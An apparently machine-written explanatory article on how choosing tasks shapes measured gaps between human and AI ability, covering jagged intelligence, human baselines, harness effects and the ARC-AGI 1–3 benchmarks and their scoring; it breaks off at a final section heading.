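# Gaps between human and AI ability found by choosing tasks, and whether they measure intelligence

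## What a gap between human and AI ability is, and how the choice of tasks reveals it

One way to compare people with an artificial intelligence (AI) system is to give both the same tasks and compare their scores. A capability gap is the difference between human and AI scores on a stated set of tasks under stated conditions. Either people or the AI may score higher. Researchers, companies and journalists often treat such gaps as evidence about whether an AI system has human-like general intelligence and, if not, how far it is from having it. A machine with such intelligence would be an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term with many competing definitions.

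Many of the best-known gaps come from tasks chosen because people do well on them and AI does badly. The leading example is ARC-AGI, a family of puzzle tests whose designers looked for such tasks. It is not obvious that such a gap measures intelligence, partly for simple arithmetical reasons.

### Six tasks and two systems

A task, for this purpose, is any problem together with a rule for scoring the answer. It could be a sum, a puzzle or a month of bookkeeping. Suppose that people and one AI system attempt six tasks, with these invented scores out of 100:

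| Task | People | AI | People minus AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 40 | +50 |
| 2 | 90 | 60 | +30 |
| 3 | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| 4 | 50 | 90 | −40 |
| 5 | 30 | 90 | −60 |
| 6 | 10 | 90 | −80 |

The AI's column is its performance profile, the list of its scores over many kinds of task before any averaging, and people have a profile too. Over all six tasks, people average 60 and the AI about 77, so the AI leads by about 17 points. A tester who uses only tasks 1 and 2 will find people ahead by 40 points, one who uses only tasks 5 and 6 will find the AI ahead by 70, and one who uses tasks 1, 2 and 6 will find them tied at about 63.

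All of these results are correct, and they all compare the same two systems. If task *i* has weight *w*ᵢ, and the weights add up to 1, the gap is the sum of *w*ᵢ × (*h*ᵢ − *a*ᵢ), where *h*ᵢ is the human score on the task and *a*ᵢ is the AI's. By changing the weights, a tester can get any result from people leading by 50 (all the weight on task 1) to the AI leading by 80 (all the weight on task 6).

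Using the whole list still involves a choice, because it gives every task equal weight. Replacing task 6 with ten variants of itself, each with the same scores, would raise the AI's average lead from 17 points to about 55. Settling the weights requires a task population, which is the full range of tasks the test stands in for, with a weight for each. People can often write this down for a narrow purpose. An office, for example, can count what its staff do in a week. The economist Joshua Gans argues in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence* that a public benchmark scores a system on one distribution of tasks while every organisation has its own, so a system with a good average can fail on the tasks that a given workflow uses most. There is no agreed task population for intelligence in general.

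Testers can also select tasks by rule. For example, a rule that keeps a task if people score at least 80 and the AI scores below 70 would keep tasks 1 and 2, giving a 40-point gap. If testers lower the AI's cut-off to 50, only task 1 remains and the gap grows to 50 points, though the AI's scores haven't changed. If a later AI scores 90 on both tasks, the rule keeps no tasks, and testers can either report that the gap has closed or look for a seventh task.

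Selected tasks can still reveal real weaknesses. The AI in the table is bad at task 1, and its excellent average would hide that from anyone who needed task 1 done. But the average gap on tasks chosen to find gaps doesn't measure the AI's overall ability. Similarly, an engineer who inspects a bridge where cracks are likely will find real cracks, but she can't work out the condition of the whole bridge from their average size.

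### Where the observation comes from

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec remarked that it is fairly easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, and difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. This became known as Moravec's paradox. It drew on experience from the early 1970s, when, as Moravec recalls in the essay *The Universal Robot*, laboratories at MIT and Stanford attached cameras and robot arms to their computers. The reasoning programs worked about as well and as fast as college freshmen, while the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed completely. A common explanation is that seeing and moving feel effortless because they evolved over millions of years, whereas abstract reasoning is recent and feels hard. If so, people can't reliably judge how hard a task is for a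 machine by how hard it feels to them.

The modern vocabulary comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a study by Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues first posted in September 2023. In it, 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group did realistic work with or without GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The "jagged technological frontier" is the uneven boundary between tasks where AI helps people and tasks that seem about equally difficult to them but where it makes their work worse. On 18 product-development tasks inside the frontier, consultants with AI finished more of the work, faster and to a higher standard. On a business case outside it, 84.5% of those without AI reached the correct recommendation, compared with 60% and 70.6% in the two groups that had AI.

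The researchers designed that second task so that "knowledge workers would excel but AI would struggle". They put the decisive details in interview notes, next to a spreadsheet that seemed complete without them, and ran several rounds of pretests to check that the task fell on the intended side of the frontier. The drop of about 19 percentage points therefore shows that a realistic task of this kind existed in 2023, but it doesn't measure how much consulting work was like it. The drop also isn't strictly a capability gap, because the experiment compared people with AI to people without it and never scored GPT-4 alone against a consultant.

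Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, gave the idea its most popular name, "jagged intelligence", on 25 July 2024. His example was a model that solved complex mathematics problems but answered incorrectly when asked whether 9.11 or 9.9 is larger. *Phrase: Jagged Intelligence* (O'Toole, 2026), a note to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, reproduces the exchange that followed. Within minutes, Ethan Mollick, a co-author of the consultant study, pointed to the earlier paper, and Karpathy conceded that he might have come across it. Jaggedness now generally means that an AI system performs unevenly across tasks that people find about equally hard.

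Karpathy also suggested why this seems so strange. In a passage quoted in *How 'jagged intelligence' can reframe the AI debate* (Metz, 2026), he wrote that people's knowledge and problem-solving abilities are highly correlated and improve together from birth to adulthood. This correlation lets an examiner learn a lot from a short test. A pupil who can't say which of two decimals is larger will almost certainly fail at competition mathematics, so the examiner can use the easy question to predict results on harder ones. Examiners could not reliably make the same inference about the models of 2024.

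The measured abilities of AI systems are still uneven. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimated eight kinds of ability for a range of AI systems. Knowledge of facts, language and social cognition were among the strongest, while planning actions and object permanence, the understanding that things still exist when out of sight, were among the weakest. The order was much the same across systems, even where their overall level differed. The weakness in object permanence may fit Moravec's observation, since infants acquire this ability.

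The gaps have become harder to describe in the most capable models. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) tried Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on work from hardware hacking to literary scholarship. Mollick judged it "almost" an AGI, often at the level of a human expert, and no longer jagged in the sense of making simple errors. Its remaining weaknesses were in taste and judgment. When asked to recreate a famous poetry course, the model first produced an accurate but joyless website. It could fix this in minutes once told, but had not recognised the problem itself.

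### What lies behind each score

In practice, scores like the table's 90 for people and 40 for an AI depend on decisions by whoever ran the test.

The human baseline is the human score used for comparison, and it depends on who took the test, how motivated they were and how the testers summarised the results. The consultants who scored 84.5% worked for a firm that hires about 1% of applicants, and their effort counted towards their bonuses. A sample of the general public would presumably have done worse, which would have made the same AI look better. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, name typical adults and experts as the two main candidates for a baseline. They propose measuring gaps by subtracting the human average from the AI's score and dividing by the human standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's scores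 spread. They cap the result, at 3 for example, so that one vastly superhuman skill can't outweigh everything else.

In Morris and colleagues' worked example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.2 on a mathematics competition where the human average was 6.24 and the standard deviation 3.5, which puts it 1.99 standard deviations above the human average. On the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, it scored 41% against a human average of 64.2%, with a standard deviation of 22.8, which puts it 1.02 standard deviations below. Using standard deviations for both tests helps because 20 points can be a large difference on one test and a trivial one on another. But Morris and colleagues describe the mathematics comparison as being with experts and the puzzle comparison as being with people at large, so part of the difference between +1.99 and −1.02 comes from the choice of humans.

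An AI's test score measures a model together with its harness, the software that controls its inputs, memory and tools during the test. The harness was central to a dispute over letter puzzles. Webb and colleagues found that language models, the text-trained systems behind chatbots, could match average human performance at analogies between strings of letters. Lewis and Mitchell scrambled the alphabet, saw the models' scores fall, and concluded that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which the models did badly unless they could run computer code. On this view, the gap depends on whether the harness lets the models run code, so it is not evidence about their ability to reason by analogy.

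That reply relies on an old distinction from linguistics between performance and competence, which Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applied to tests of AI. Performance is what a system does on a test, and competence is the underlying ability the test is meant to reveal. A student can pass by cheating, or know the material but panic and fail. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, complain that researchers use the distinction almost entirely to explain away AI's successes, and hardly ever its failures.

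Lakretz and colleagues found that people beat language models at a grammar task, matching a verb to a distant subject across several nested clauses. Lampinen then showed that this lead came from the test conditions. The people had received instructions, training and feedback, but the models had not. When Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the human participants had faced.

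This kind of argument could excuse any failure, so it needs a limit. Millière and Rathkopf count a side demand as an excuse only if it lowers the score and is conceptually separate from the ability being tested. That separation is fairly clear for grammar but debatable for the scrambled alphabet, because people also have to keep track of how many letters to move along, and handling such steps could reasonably be considered part of reasoning by analogy. There is also some evidence that the excuse is weaker for larger models trained on more data. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, found that more demanding test formats lowered scores on four kinds of task, and that the effect was largest in models with fewer parameters and less training data. They did not test the far stronger models of late 2026, but a failure by one of those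 is probably harder to blame on the format.

### From gaps to intelligence

Even when the baseline is sensible and the harness is fair, a gap between human and AI ability is a fact about tasks. Whether it is also a gap in intelligence depends on what "intelligence" means, and people use the word in two senses that are easy to confuse.

In one sense it is a single underlying capacity, something a system brings to any problem, including problems unlike those it has met before. François Chollet, who created ARC-AGI, relies on this sense when he tells Metz that AI "does not have general intelligence" but "a lot of different skills". More skills would not change his verdict, because skills are not what he is counting. (Whether the scores of AI systems behave as if one common factor lay behind them is a statistical question, with its own literature.)

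The other sense is breadth of success. Mollick's working definition of AGI uses this sense. It describes an AI "as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks" that one can do with a computer. The skills themselves count here, and the word "most" allows for some failures. Morris and colleagues also consider breadth, but more strictly. They treat generality as a floor, a level that a system reaches across the whole range of abilities, with peaks above it. The AI in the table does well on Mollick's kind of test but less well on a floor measured against people, because it scores 50 points below them on task 1. In raw scores, though, its floor is 40 and the human floor is 10. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that jaggedness is a human-centred idea, since a system whose peaks and valleys matched ours would count as smooth.

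Arguments that start from selected tasks and end with general intelligence rest on one or more of three claims:

- The existence claim: if some task is easy for people and hard for an AI, that AI is not generally intelligent.
- The distance claim: the size of a gap on chosen tasks measures how far an AI is from general intelligence.
- The closing claim: when nobody can find such a gap any more, the AI is generally intelligent.

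The nine cases that follow, from visual puzzles to paid freelance work, each test these claims. The claims are logically separate, so a case that supports one may not support the others. The distance claim does not follow from the existence claim or the closing claim. Together, the existence and closing claims define a generally intelligent AI as one that has no such gap left to find. But someone can accept the existence claim and reject the closing claim, because they think having no easy failures is necessary but not sufficient for general intelligence.

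These claims also need different evidence. A single task is enough for the existence claim, however the tester found it, provided that the failure is one of competence. Its weakness is that it rules out so much. Some people cannot recognise faces, which nearly everyone else finds easy, and nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence, so a defender has to explain why an isolated failure should be stronger evidence against a machine. In the capacity sense, a partial answer is that the failure shows the machine has a collection of skills and no general ability. The distance claim needs far more than one task, because a distance depends on how tasks are weighted, and the weights depend on a task population. The closing claim depends on how widely people have searched, because a designer who has run out of hard puzzles of one type has learned little about tasks that aren't puzzles.

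## ARC-AGI-1 and 2: puzzles chosen to be easy for people and hard for AI

The ARC-AGI puzzles grew out of an argument about why machines could beat world champions without seeming very intelligent. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argued that this happened because AI was tested on particular skills, such as chess. He proposed testing how efficiently a system learns new skills instead.

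### Why skill is weak evidence of intelligence

In 1973 the computer scientist Allen Newell listed what people use when they play chess, including planning, reasoning, memory and several kinds of learning. Researchers hoped that a chess machine would need these too. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 with hand-written chess knowledge and a search through possible moves, and neither the program nor its methods were much use outside similar board games. Chollet argues that because nobody is born knowing chess, a person who plays well must have learned it using abilities that also serve for other things, so their skill is good evidence of those abilities. A program can reach the same level using methods that don't help with other tasks.

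Chollet describes two such routes, which he calls ways to "buy" skill. The first is built-in knowledge. An engineer who works out the answer to an IQ-test question and writes it into a program has shown only her own intelligence. The second is data. A table could store millions of situations from a video game, each with a good move, and handle a new situation by looking up the most similar one. With enough entries, it would play that game well but be useless at any other. Chollet thought the learning systems of the time were fairly similar to such a table. OpenAI Five learned the video game Dota 2 from 45,000 years' worth of play and beat top players, yet within days of its public release weaker players had found reliable ways to beat it.

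If developers can raise a system's skill in these ways, its score means little unless we know what knowledge it started with and how much it practised. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills on tasks that require it to adapt, given its prior knowledge and experience.

The formula behind this definition is an average over a chosen set of tasks:

*I* = average over tasks of [ *ω* × *θ* × Σ *p*(*C*) × *GD* / (*P* + *E*) ]

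Here *θ* is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, and *ω* is the value people place on reaching it. The sum runs over every course of training *C* that would get the system to that level, weighted by its probability *p*(*C*). The other three quantities use a measure called algorithmic complexity. *H*(*S*) is the length of the shortest program that outputs *S*, and *H*(*S* | *x*) is the length of the shortest program that does so when it gets *x* for free. If *S* is the shortest adequate solution to the task, then:

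- *P*, for priors, is [*H*(*S*) − *H*(*S* | system at the start)] / *H*(*S*). This is the share of the solution that the system contains before it begins.
- *E*, for experience, adds up *H*(*S* | system) − *H*(*S* | system and new data) over all the training steps, and divides the total by *H*(*S*). This is the relevant new information the system receives. A slow learner that needs the same information three times has it counted three times.
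- *GD*, for generalisation difficulty, is *H*(*S* | *R* and system at the start) / *H*(*S*), where *R* is the shortest program that gets every training example right. This is the share of the solution that neither *R* nor the system's starting knowledge supplies.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two systems reach the same skill on a task where *GD* is 0.6, and both start with *P* at 0.2. One learns what it needs the first time it is shown, so *E* is 0.8 and the fraction is 0.6 / 1.0 = 0.6. The other needs a lot of repetition, so *E* is 2.8 and the fraction is 0.6 / 3.0 = 0.2. The first therefore counts as three times as intelligent on this task.

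Using the formula still requires someone to choose which tasks to average over, as a simple average does, and what *ω* to give each. Chollet accepts this. He restricts the comparison to tasks that matter to people, and argues that general intelligence is a matter of degree and scope, not something a system either has or lacks. He also presents his definition as one useful option among many. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply written as a dialogue, one speaker grants that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that it is the whole of it.

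### What a puzzle tests

No program can compute *H* in general, so nobody can score a real system with the formula. The puzzles are a practical substitute. Each one shows about three pairs of coloured grids on average. The solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

In one of Chollet's examples, the first grid of each pair contains several small shapes and the second contains only one of them. A solver who saw a single pair might guess that the rule is to keep the largest shape, or the one nearest a corner. Comparing several pairs should rule out these guesses and leave the intended rule, which is to keep the shape that appears most often. The solver then counts the shapes in the test grid and draws the most common one on a blank grid, choosing the grid's height and width and the colour of every cell. Every cell must be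 correct. Chollet originally allowed three attempts, and the current rules allow two.

Solving this puzzle requires the idea of an object and the ability to count, but no words or facts about the world. Chollet limited the puzzles to what developmental psychologists call Core Knowledge, the assumptions people are born with or acquire very early. Core Knowledge has four parts: objects hold together and persist, some things pursue goals, small quantities can be compared and added, and space has basic properties such as symmetry and inside versus outside. He excluded even arrows, because people have to learn what they mean. He wanted people and machines to have a similar starting point so that comparing how fast they learn would be fair.

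The test uses only part of the formula. It measures skill as the proportion of puzzles solved. Every solver sees the same few examples of each rule, so experience of the rule is roughly constant. But the test doesn't measure priors. The puzzles require only Core Knowledge, but solvers can bring more than that, and a language model may have trained on much of the internet and thousands of similar puzzles. Chollet wrote in 2019 that systems with more extensive priors than the test assumes shouldn't take it, which, read strictly, excludes every modern chatbot.

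He also admitted that he had no measure of the puzzles' generalisation difficulty and had not shown that they were valid, meaning that scores on them predict success at anything else. The percentage score also leaves out efficiency, which is central to the definition. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the puzzles, reports that systems with similar accuracy can differ more than a thousandfold in efficiency when their costs are included.

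To stop developers from training on the answers, the organisers keep some puzzles hidden. Contest entries run offline, and their final ranking depends on a private set that no outsider has seen. Commercial models run on their owners' servers, so the organisers test them on a "semi-private" set, which has some risk of leaking. Even the private set of ARC-AGI-1 leaked a little information, because each score gave contestants a hint about what worked. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) estimates that contestants received about 10,000 scores on the same 100 hidden puzzles between 2020 and 2024.

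### Who can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-2?

A more serious weakness of ARC-AGI-1 was that many of its puzzles could be solved by brute force. The best entry in the first contest, in 2020, solved 20% of the private puzzles, but all the entries together solved 49%, mostly by searching through combinations of simple operations. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps the format but has puzzles that are meant to resist such searches. In one of them, coloured rectangles with holes show how to colour other shapes, so a shape with two holes, for example, takes the colour of the rectangle with two holes. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), AI systems looked for symmetries and other visual patterns in puzzles of this kind but did not treat the symbols as standing for anything.

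The designers found such weak spots by testing models, so AI failures affected the kinds of puzzle they wrote. (Other test-makers go further and throw out individual questions that models answer correctly.) The designers also used human results to decide which puzzles to keep. Chollet and colleagues tested 407 people in San Diego, paying them $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session plus $5 for each puzzle they solved. On average, about nine or ten people tried each puzzle. The designers dropped a puzzle as too hard unless at least two people solved it within two attempts, or solved part of it if it had several test grids.

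This is the basis for the ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit that runs the tests, to say that humans can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-2. Several other human scores are in circulation:

| Human score | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 100% | Puzzles that at least two testers solved, at least in part |
| 75% | Successful attempts after selection, averaged puzzle by puzzle |
| 66% | Test grids solved, out of all those attempted, after selection |
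| 62% | The same for all candidates, including puzzles later dropped |
| 60% | The average given at the launch |
| 53% or lower | An outside estimate for the semi-private puzzles |

Johnivan (2025) reported the 60% figure in *New AI Benchmark ARC-AGI-2 'Significantly Raises the Bar for AI'*. The lowest estimate comes from the online post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, which uses a chart to estimate that about 4.8 of the nine or ten people who tried the typical semi-private puzzle solved it.

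So "100%" means that at least two people on a panel solved each puzzle, not that any one person solved everything or that most people can solve each puzzle. Hard puzzles can also pass this lenient test by chance, and they then count as solvable by humans. If ten people each have a one-in-ten chance of solving a puzzle, the probability that at least two succeed is 1 − 0.9¹⁰ − 10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹, or about 26%. If each has a one-in-five chance, it is about 62%.

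Pooling answers also raises AI scores. The 49% from 2020 is the combined score of a group of entries, and the best single entry scored 20%. By December 2024, a large ensemble of contest entries could solve 81% of the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, while the prize-winning entry alone scored 53.5%. Comparing a human panel with a single AI system therefore gives people an advantage unrelated to how well any of them reason.

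The individual averages may understate people's ability, though. The post points out that participants had 90 minutes and earned $5 per solution, so they could earn the most by quickly skipping hard puzzles. A few puzzles may also have more than one reasonable answer. Chollet expected a smart person to score over 95% without training, which could be true even if the average is 60%. But a test isn't easy for people in general if the average person fails part of it.

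### From 20% to 95.8%

Between 2020 and early 2024, developers scaled up language models by a factor of more than 10,000, but the best score from any method on ARC-AGI-1 reached only about 34%. GPT-4o scored 5%. Progress came from methods that adapt to each puzzle during the test, either by training briefly on its examples or by reasoning at length before answering.

| Date | System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
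|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Contest winner | 20% | – |
| November 2024 | Contest winner | 53.5% | – |
| December 2024 | OpenAI's o3, preview | 75.7% to 87.5% | – |
| May 2025 | OpenAI's o3, as released | 53% | 3% |
| November 2025 | Contest winner | – | 24% |
| December 2025 | OpenAI's GPT-5.2 | – | 52.9% |
| November 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | – | 95.8% |
| December 2026 | Contest winner | – | 91.25% |

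The rows aren't strictly comparable, because contest entries run on limited hardware and are tested on the private set. The two versions of o3 also differ. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of the public training puzzles, and its higher-scoring run used 172 times as much computing as its lower-scoring one. ARC Prize now estimates that the higher-scoring run cost about $4,560 per puzzle, compared with roughly $5 for a person.

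By late 2026 the best AI scores on ARC-AGI-2 were close to the maximum. The 95.8% is an ARC Prize figure that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in November. It disproved a prediction in the post on human baselines, whose author had expected never to see a score above 95%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four contest teams passed the foundation's 85% target on the private set, led by Yi-Chia Chen with 91.25%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry, which reached 87.22% on the public leaderboard using a compressed open-source model and no internet access. Independent agents wrote and tested programs that transformed the grids, and another agent checked and revised their answers. Frieder attributes the result to many small design and training choices rather than a single idea.

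Whether AI still trails people depends on which human baseline is used. GPT-6.2 Astra is about 4 points behind the human panel but about 36 points ahead of the average person, who scores 60%. AI had nearly reached that average by the end of 2025.

The same model can have very different gaps to human performance depending on the puzzles, which complicates the foundation's stated aim of measuring the "residual gap" between current AI and human-level AGI. In May 2025 the released o3 scored 53% on ARC-AGI-1, where online workers had averaged 64% on the public puzzles, and 3% on ARC-AGI-2, where people averaged 60%. It trailed people by 11 points on the first test and 57 on the second. Against the foundation's preferred baselines of 98% and 100%, the gaps were 45 and 97 points.

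### Signs that models had learned the format

High scores would mean less if models had practised for the test. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) report a possible sign of such practice from their checks of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. Models receive the grids as lists of whole numbers, and the foundation's prompt mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor colours. In its reasoning, the model still called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours ARC-AGI uses for those numbers in its pictures.

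This is good evidence that the model's training data included a lot of ARC-AGI material, but not that it included the hidden puzzles. Some exposure is legitimate, since the foundation publishes training puzzles partly to teach the format. Practice on a huge scale is a bigger worry. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) outlines how this could work. A model invents new puzzles, solves them, checks the solutions and trains on the reasoning that succeeded, repeating the process until it has covered millions of puzzles. Few hidden puzzles would then be very different from ones it had practised. The model would be a more sophisticated version of Chollet's lookup table, storing ways of reasoning instead of moves.

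In 2019 Chollet wanted puzzles that would be hard to generate artificially, for this reason, but the winners of the 2025 contest relied heavily on synthetic puzzles. The foundation believes that leading models have also benefited from dense practice, whether or not their developers intended it, though Chollet and colleagues say they can't quantify the effect. In the formula, practice increases what a system knows in advance, so the same score indicates less intelligence, and the published percentages can't be corrected for that. It is also unclear whether a model that draws the right grid has acquired the rule as a skill it can reuse on closely related problems, which *PotARCin* (2026) examines for ARC-AGI-1.

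### Kamradt's definition of AGI

Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, has made the existence and closing claims most directly. In an interview for Scientific American's *AI's Achilles Heel*, he offered an "observational definition" of AGI, under which it arrives when, and only when, nobody can find another problem that "humans can do but AI cannot". He distinguished this from the test itself, which covers a narrow domain and so, by the foundation's own account, does not measure AGI.

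Chollet had proposed a similar criterion in December 2024, but only for tasks that are *easy* for *regular* people. If a problem counts as one that "humans can do" whenever two people in ten solve it, the typical San Diego tester would not count as generally intelligent either, because they failed perhaps a third of the puzzles that others solved. Chollet's wording avoids this absurd result, but it also excludes the puzzles that most people failed, so fewer of an AI's failures on ARC-AGI-2 count against it.

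For the models of 2020 to 2024, failing the puzzles probably did show that they lacked a general ability. They failed nearly all of the puzzles, enormous increases in scale barely helped, and scores jumped once developers taught models to reason at length about a new problem. The foundation points out that the same change helped make AI useful for programming, so the puzzles had exposed a weakness that mattered well beyond ARC-AGI. This is probably the best evidence for choosing tasks as ARC-AGI does. But it rests on a pattern across hundreds of puzzles and several years, and on an explanation of that pattern, while the existence claim needs only one puzzle.

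Single failures are much harder to interpret. People saw coloured pictures while models got lists of numbers, a side demand that may have lowered the models' scores without testing their reasoning. Scores also depend on the harness, the software that runs the model. Gemini 3 Pro solved 31% of ARC-AGI-2 on its own and 54% inside software from the company Poetiq that had it refine its answers repeatedly, which raised the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31. So the model had most of what it needed to solve at least some of the puzzles it had failed. A defender of the existence claim could reply that knowing when to check and revise is part of intelligence, and that Poetiq's engineers had supplied that part.

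In 2019, Chollet suggested that a system that solved ARC at a human level could learn a wide range of human tasks from a few demonstrations, though he called this "highly speculative" and compared it to Newell's hopes for chess. When the o3 preview came close to the best human scores, he called it a genuine breakthrough in adapting to new tasks. But he also wrote that "Passing ARC-AGI does not equate to achieving AGI", and that o3 was not yet AGI because it still failed some very easy tasks. He predicted that o3 might score under 30% on ARC-AGI-2.

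Much simpler systems can also solve some of these puzzles, which is another reason not to read too much into a pass. A network with 7 million parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of a chatbot, reached 45% on ARC-AGI-1 after training on such puzzles. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, describes a program with no neural network that solves 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, using about 30 seconds of processor time on each. They see this as a sign of real but modest fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. But neither system could hold a conversation or plan a trip, and a perfect score from a larger puzzle-solver would still leave open whether it could do such things.

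On the closing claim, running out of grid puzzles only means that the search for gaps has to continue elsewhere. The foundation has continued it with the interactive games of ARC-AGI-3 and a planned ARC-AGI-4 about inventing new ideas, and it calls the gap a moving target by definition. Kamradt's definition requires this continued search because it concerns whether people can find another gap, not whether AI has closed the last one. Critics could still fairly call this moving the goalposts. The definition also means that no score on any finished test could ever show that AGI had arrived.

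## ARC-AGI-3: from under 1% in March 2026 to 100% in November

The grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and 2 give the solver all the evidence at once. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, consists of small video games without instructions, so a player must experiment to learn what the controls do and what counts as winning. The best AI model scored about 0.5% at launch, and in November one scored 100%. The models improved a great deal in those eight months, but a large part of the rise came from different software that the foundation began using to run them.

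### Games without instructions

On each turn the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player then presses one of up to five keys, clicks on a cell or undoes the last move, and sees how the grid changes. Nothing happens between turns, so fast reflexes don't help.

In a made-up example, pressing a key moves a small square up until it reaches a grey cell, while a bar at the edge of the grid gets shorter. The player would have to guess that grey cells are walls and that the bar shows how many moves are left, then work out how to finish the level. The goal could be to reach a shape or copy a pattern, and no text explains which.

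Each game has several levels. The first is a tutorial that should be easy for both people and machines, and later levels combine ideas from the earlier ones. The foundation's technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3*, specifies at least six levels per game but works out its scoring for five. As with the puzzles, the designers assumed only Core Knowledge and avoided letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go".

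The paper names four abilities a player needs: exploring, building a model of how the game works, choosing a goal, and planning how to reach it. The older puzzles mainly tested modelling. Solvers already knew the goal, which was to draw the missing grid, and had nothing to explore.

### How the foundation chose the games

The foundation set up its own game studio and tested 414 candidate games on 486 members of the public. Ten people tried each game at a centre in San Francisco, and the designers kept it only if at least two of them finished every level the first time they encountered it. Games that failed went back to their developers. The final test has 135 games: 25 public, 55 semi-private and 55 fully private. The private games are harder than the public ones and mostly work in different ways, so practice on the public set is of limited use.

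As with ARC-AGI-2, a game can count as solvable by humans even if most people fail it, although many of the games were finished by six or more people.

The designers also tested the games with software that chose moves at random, which was supposed to win a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts. They allowed tutorial levels to be easier to win by chance, and random play wins the first level of one public game once in 355 attempts. Such checks guard against success through trial and error, which the winning entry in a preview contest had mostly relied on in the summer of 2025. That entry, a small neural network that learned to predict which actions would change the picture, scored 12.58% on three hidden games.

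The designers used early AI results to check their choices, and the limit on random play removes games that a machine could win by simple trial and error. The selection therefore favours games that were hard for the AI models of early 2026, although the paper lists no rule for discarding a game because a model had won it.

### A score based on the number of moves

For each level, the foundation takes a human baseline of *h* actions, divides it by the number of actions *a* that the AI used, and squares the result:

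level score = (*h* / *a*)²

A level that the AI doesn't finish scores 0. An AI that beats the baseline can earn slightly more than 100% on a level, up to a ceiling that the paper's text puts at 115%. (The formula as printed would allow 132%, because it applies the ceiling before squaring.)

The score for a game is a weighted average of its level scores. Level 1 has weight 1, level 2 has weight 2, and so on, so in a five-level game the first level, which is the tutorial, counts for 1/15 and the last for 5/15. The game score can't exceed the weighted share of levels finished, so an AI can't make up for levels it didn't finish by being very fast on the others. The overall score is the average over all games.

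Suppose one agent finishes all five levels of a game but uses twice as many actions as the baseline on each. It scores (1/2)² = 0.25 on every level, so its game score is 25%. Another agent matches the baseline on levels 1 to 3 but never finishes level 4. Its game score is (1 + 2 + 3) / 15, or 40%.

Many people would say that the slower agent did better, because it won the game. Without the squaring, the formula would also rank that agent higher, because it would score 50% and the other would still score 40%. So the choice of exponent determines which agent appears closer to human ability.

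The foundation chose squaring because it thought giving half marks for taking twice as many actions was too generous. It wanted the score to distinguish nearly human play from wasteful play, and to give little credit for finishing a game by brute force. This fits Chollet's view of intelligence as efficiency in learning. But his view doesn't imply an exponent of 2 rather than 1 or 3, and the choice of exponent can greatly change scores between 0 and 100%.

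The formula also makes very low scores hard to interpret. An agent that finished only the tutorial in four of the 55 semi-private games, at human speed, would score about 0.5%, roughly what the best model scored in March. To limit costs, the foundation stops a model once it has used five times the human median number of actions on a level. A model that finishes just within this limit therefore earns about 4% of the level's full credit, and one that needs more actions fails the level.

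Only actions count toward the score. The paper calls it an "opinionated decision" to let the number of actions stand in for time, computing, data and risk. A model can write pages of reasoning before each move without lowering its score.

### Whose speed counts as human

The foundation bases the baseline for a level on the people who finished it. It ranks them by how many actions they used and takes the middle person's count, or the higher of the two middle counts if the number of people is even. It calls this the upper-median human and describes the choice as strong but still representative. Using the lowest count would let one lucky or brilliant player set the standard.

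However, the people who failed don't affect the baseline. In the paper's example, four or five people finish a level and the third-fastest sets the baseline. Since ten people tried the game, that person did better than most. The foundation also picks the middle finisher separately for each level, so scoring 100% on a whole game may mean matching different people on different levels.

The average person therefore scores well below 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's gameplay logs that the average human tester scored 48%. If so, a "human-level" score of 100% is about twice what the average tester got.

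There are reasons to leave people who failed out of the baseline. The foundation paid testers much as it had for ARC-AGI-2, so some probably gave up on games they could have finished. It also excluded a few who rushed through with little effort. If the aim is to measure how quickly people learn a game when they do learn it, the finishers are the right group. But the foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. With this baseline, the average human falls short of that standard on games the foundation chose because they are easy for humans.

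### From 0.5% to 100%

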